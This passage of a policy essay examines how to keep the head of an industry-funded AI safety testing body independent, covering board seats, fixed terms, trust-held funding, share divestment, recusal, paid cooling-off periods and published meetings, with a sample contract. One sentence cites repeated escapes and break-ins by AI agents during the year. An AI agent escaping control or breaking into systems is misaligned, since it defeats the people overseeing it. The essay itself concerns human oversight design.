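If a board has four independent members and three from industry, industry would control any meeting that two of the independents missed. To guard against this, the charter could also require three of the four independent members to approve any decision about the head's appointment, pay or removal.

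Ireland's AI Office has a board of seven, chaired by Mary Doyle, a former senior civil servant. According to The Irish Times, two members work for companies, the media firm Shutterstock and the fund services group Carne. Neither company is a frontier lab, so the government found people with industry experience who had no obvious tie to one. But the office's board doesn't need to be able to judge tests of the newest models. A board that does might have to rely on a technical committee, with lab staff allowed to advise but not vote.

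### A fixed term

A head who can lose her job over one unwelcome finding has a strong reason not to publish it. Her contract could set a five-year term and let the board remove her only for serious misconduct, a breach of the conflict-of-interest rules, long incapacity or persistent failure to do the job. It should also state that a dispute with a lab is never sufficient reason to remove her. The term shouldn't be renewable, because a head who hopes for a second term may try to please the people who can grant it.

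The main drawback is that the board may be stuck with a mediocre head for five years, which is a long time in AI. It could pay her to leave early, but with three years left at $600,000 a year, that would cost $1.8 million. The labs might be glad to contribute that much to remove a strict head, so the board's independent members should control any settlement.

Congress would find it harder to protect CAISI's director in this way, because in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A duty to give Congress written reasons for a removal would be a weaker safeguard, but it might at least have produced an official explanation of what happened to Collin Burns.

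### The Council on Foreign Relations proposals

A head whose job is safe can still lose her budget. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy liken lab-funded evaluators to the rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. In July 2026 they proposed dividing an AI overseer's work in three:

- One organisation would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", using no money from AI companies.
- The labs would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops AI benchmarks.
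- Public-interest institutions would test the models. RAND could supply expertise in national security, for example, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, could supply expertise in civil rights.

Dividing the work among three organisations would reduce how much a lab could gain from influencing any one head, since nobody would both write the standard and decide whether a model met it. But the three organisations would need three leaders and could blame each other when something went wrong. The article also doesn't identify who would provide the neutral funding.

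The labs would make multi-year commitments that tie funding to model access, including access to models they use internally and haven't released. A lab then couldn't quietly withdraw its funding or access. Without such a commitment, a tester might have enough funding but no access to the models it needs to test.

If three labs equally funded a body with a budget of about $80 million a year, roughly what AISI gets, each would pay about $27 million a year. Each could deposit five years of funding, about $133 million, with an independent trustee who paid the body on a fixed schedule. A lab that disliked a finding couldn't get its deposit back. The labs would regain leverage as the fund ran down, so each would need to add another year of funding every year. A company that never joined still wouldn't have to contribute. Only a law could impose a levy on every frontier lab, and it would need to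 exempt small developers so that the fee didn't protect the largest labs from competition.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also want the body to reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. It would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model, and admit that its early findings are provisional. They propose conflict rules for evaluators but don't explain how the body should choose or remove its head, so their design would work best alongside an independent board and a fixed term.

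### Selling shares

Divestment removes a head's financial reason to help one lab or delay another. Alphabet's shares trade on the stock market, so a new head could sell them in a day. Anthropic and OpenAI had yet to go public in October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, and shares in a private company are much harder to sell. The company can often block a sale or buy the shares first, and employees may have to wait until it arranges a sale. A new head might therefore need help or permission from a lab she was about to oversee.

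The body could require the lab to buy an appointee's shares before she starts, at the price outside investors most recently paid. She would give up any shares she hadn't yet earned. Putting shares in a trust isn't enough if she knows they are still there. The body also shouldn't compensate her for the shares she gives up, because the labs would in effect be paying her a large sum.

The tax could deter candidates. Federal officials who sell investments to meet ethics rules can usually postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest in approved funds or government bonds, but the head of a private body can't. On a $5 million gain, she could immediately owe about $1.2 million in federal tax at the top rate for long-term gains. She would also miss any later rise in the shares, which might be worth more than her salary if she were leaving a successful lab.

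### Recusal with a named deputy

Selling shares doesn't end loyalty to old colleagues, so the head may also have to leave some decisions to someone else. The contract should list the companies involved and name the deputy who will decide cases about them. The head should receive no papers on those cases. The deputy should report on them to an independent board member, because a deputy who needs the head's support for a promotion may guess what the head wants and do it.

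Because there are so few labs, she would give up much of the job if she also recused herself from general standards. The board could instead ask an outside expert to check whether a draft standard unusually favoured her former employer.

### Would a one-year ban work better in AI than in banking?

A cooling-off period reduces both the reward for leniency and the value of what a former head can tell a lab. Secrets about models should lose their value quickly. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times. By contrast, a bank examiner's knowledge of a bank's loans may stay useful for years.

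Suppose the value of secret information halves every six months in AI and every four years in banking. After a year, an AI tester's secrets would retain a quarter of their value and a bank examiner's about 84%. These invented rates show why the same one-year ban could protect AI secrets better than banking secrets. The ban would do less about the AI tester's contacts or her knowledge of how the testers think. If the body certified processes, as the Council on Foreign Relations article recommends, her knowledge of its methods might also stay useful for longer.

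The ban could also affect the director's decisions in office. In the earlier invented example, she gained $150,000 by approving a model she should have delayed, because a job at the lab would pay her $2 million more than her next-best job. Suppose the extra pay is $500,000 a year for four years, the ban delays her start without extending the job, and she earns as much during the ban as her next-best job would pay.

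| Ban | Gain in expected lab pay from approving | Exposure cost and lost reputation | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $250,000 | Approve, by $150,000 |
| One year; her skills keep their value | $300,000 | $250,000 | Approve, by $50,000 |
| One year; the lab's later offers fall by a quarter because her skills have dated | $225,000 | $250,000 | Delay, by $25,000 |
| Two years; her skills keep their value | $200,000 | $250,000 | Delay, by $50,000 |

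In the third row, her knowledge goes out of date quickly, so the one-year ban is enough to change her decision. But if she later gets the lab job, the ban costs her $875,000 in extra pay, compared with $500,000 if her skills had kept their value. An honest director who had delayed every dangerous model would lose the same $875,000.

The body could lower that cost by paying her normal salary for the year and letting her teach, publish research or work for a government. At $600,000 per departure, this would average $120,000 a year over a five-year term, or 0.15% of an $80 million budget. A paid ban would therefore cost the body little, though the salary might be far less than a lab would have paid her.

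Enforcement is harder. California, where several labs are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking another job. An agreement among the labs not to hire her could raise an antitrust problem. Paying her through a year's notice period would probably be safer, but she could resign and give up the money. A law covering the heads of approved bodies would be more reliable.

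### Publishing meetings and waivers

Favours are less risky when they are secret. In the same invented example, the director would have delayed the model if the chance of exposure had been high enough. A public record of her meetings with labs and politicians might not raise that chance enough by itself, but it would help journalists and rival labs notice a sudden change in her decisions.

The body could publish the date, subject and participants of meetings within 30 days. If it exempted the head from a conflict rule, it would publish the reasons before she used the exemption. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and less open conversation, and some people may move their discussions to informal events.

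Test results need more care because a full report could help an attacker. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. The body should define these levels before its first alarming result, since an official who wants to hide an embarrassing finding could otherwise call it a security secret. The Associated Press contrasted AI testing with car safety testing, in which the government crashes cars and publishes the results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the AP that decisions about AI safety should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye".

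### How strict can the rules be?

Strict rules exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, but loose rules may leave the head dependent on a few possible employers. How much harm strict rules do depends partly on how many people the body needs to hire.

Suppose 60 people could do the head's job, and a ban on anyone with ties to an AI lab in the past three years excludes 45 of them. If each of the remaining 15 has a 20% chance of accepting, and they decide independently, there is a 96% chance that at least one accepts. If strict rules on shareholdings and later jobs halve each person's chance of accepting, that falls to 79%. With the same rules and only five eligible people, it falls to 41%.

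These numbers are also invented, and the person who accepts the job may not be the best of the 15. But a body needs only one head, so it can exclude most of the field for that post, which it can't do when hiring 200 staff. The strictest rules should therefore cover the head, the deputy and whoever approves auditors. A junior tester might need only to sell her shares, avoid working on her old employer's models for a year and report any talks about a new job.

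The pool of candidates could also grow. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want evaluation to become a profession of its own, "rather than a waystation to frontier company employment". They suggest stable careers and scholarships for students who agree to work in the public interest. That might eventually ease the trade-off, but it won't produce an experienced head by early 2027.

### Could a self-regulator be independent enough?

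Supporters of self-regulation argue that the labs know most about the technology. Gold reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier". He wanted the companies to work out standards alongside the government. The labs can also pay for testing that CAISI can't afford, and they could start before Congress passes a law. The head of a private body would also have some protection from a president, which seems more valuable now that CAISI staff reportedly answer to the White House.

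Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive who is now a venture capitalist, thinks AI labs can't keep assessing themselves. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that another 10 or 20 years of this "ain't going to happen". He wants minimum standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every company, though not necessarily tests before release. An independent head could address his objection to self-assessment, but couldn't impose standards on a lab that refused to join the body.

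Robinson called self-policing under the White House accord "no substitute for hard law". Congress could write a lasting duty to cooperate into law and let a regulator update the tests. That flexibility would address a concern the accord's supporters could raise, that a law would date quickly if new models arrive every few weeks.

Sarah Myers West, a former Federal Trade Commission adviser who co-leads the research group AI Now, argued that self-regulation has consistently failed. INPO is a partial counterexample, but a government regulator backed it. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that even outside evaluators can face undue pressure when companies hire them. He also asked whether companies in a democracy should have the power to make decisions with such large social consequences. A protected budget would reduce the pressure on evaluators, but it wouldn't give the labs'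 organisation a democratic mandate.

The companies told the Associated Press that they were already accepting outside scrutiny. OpenAI was finalising contracts with independent safety assessors, and Anthropic was bringing in outside evaluators. These arrangements could help if the contracts stop the labs from ending them early. According to Fladgate, Mark Zuckerberg argued that labs already have strong natural incentives to develop AI safely without coordinating. The year's repeated escapes and break-ins by AI agents suggest that those incentives haven't been enough.

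Elon Musk suggested that competing labs test one another's models before release. A rival would have good reason to look for flaws, but also to exaggerate them, and it would learn commercial secrets. A neutral head would still have to settle disputes. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission warned that coordination between labs could look like "moat digging" to keep competitors out. Open-source developers on the board could object to rules that served no safety purpose.

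A private body looks most defensible as a temporary arrangement, because the critics have the stronger argument about enforcement but the supporters have a good argument about starting early. Its charter could require a public review after two years, in which the independent board members would report which labs had refused tests or ignored findings. Congress could then see where voluntary cooperation had failed.

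### Terms for a former science adviser

Suppose a former director of the White House science office agrees to lead an industry-funded body. She left government almost two years ago, owns Alphabet shares and advises a venture fund that invests in AI start-ups. She is invented, although Arati Prabhakar, from SAFA's reported shortlist, once held the same post. The contract could have these terms:

1. The board appoints her for one five-year term, from the nominating committee's two names.
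2. An independent trustee pays her $600,000 a year from the labs' deposits. She gets no bonus and accepts no other payment from a lab.
3. The board can remove her only for the listed causes. Three of its four independent members must agree and publish their reasons.
4. Within 60 days she sells her Alphabet shares and any others in labs, their large investors or their main chip suppliers. She keeps only diversified funds, and leaves the venture fund before she starts.
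5. For two years, her deputy decides any case in which a company she advised, or a close former White House colleague, has a direct interest. She takes no part in election campaigns.
6. She reports any approach about a job within two working days, even if she turns it down. If she holds talks with a lab, her deputy handles its cases until a year after the talks end.
7. When she leaves, she stays on the payroll for 12 months and does no work for labs, their large investors or groups that lobby for them. She can teach, publish or work for a government.
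8. The body publishes this contract, her meetings with labs and politicians, and the reasons for any exemption.

The fifth term covers political loyalty, which rules about industry ties would miss. The sixth applies from the first approach, to avoid the gap that the Farkas case exposed. The terms don't replace federal law, including the rule that permanently bars a former official from representing the body to the government on specific matters she handled in office.

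If the candidate were instead a researcher who left a lab six months ago, the board would need to change several terms.

| Issue | Former science adviser | Former lab researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Sells listed shares within 60 days | The lab buys her shares before she starts; she gives up any she hasn't earned |
| Old promises | She checks with her former office about confidential information | The lab releases her from any promise not to criticise it |
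| Cases she can't decide | Companies she advised and close former colleagues, for two years | Her old lab, for at least two years |
| General standards | Takes part normally | An outside expert checks whether a draft favours her old lab |
| Deputy | A scientist who can challenge a lab's evidence | An experienced administrator with no tie to her old lab |
| Next job | 12 months away from all labs | 24 months away from her old lab, 12 from the others |

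The researcher would cost more to appoint and could do less of the job in her first two years. A longer ban on returning to her old lab would be hard to enforce in California, and no contract can require her to stop seeing AI as her former colleagues do. The board might accept these drawbacks if her technical judgement were much better than anyone else's. The science adviser would probably be the safer choice if she could find a strong chief scientist and the board had checked that she could follow an argument between that scientist and a lab.
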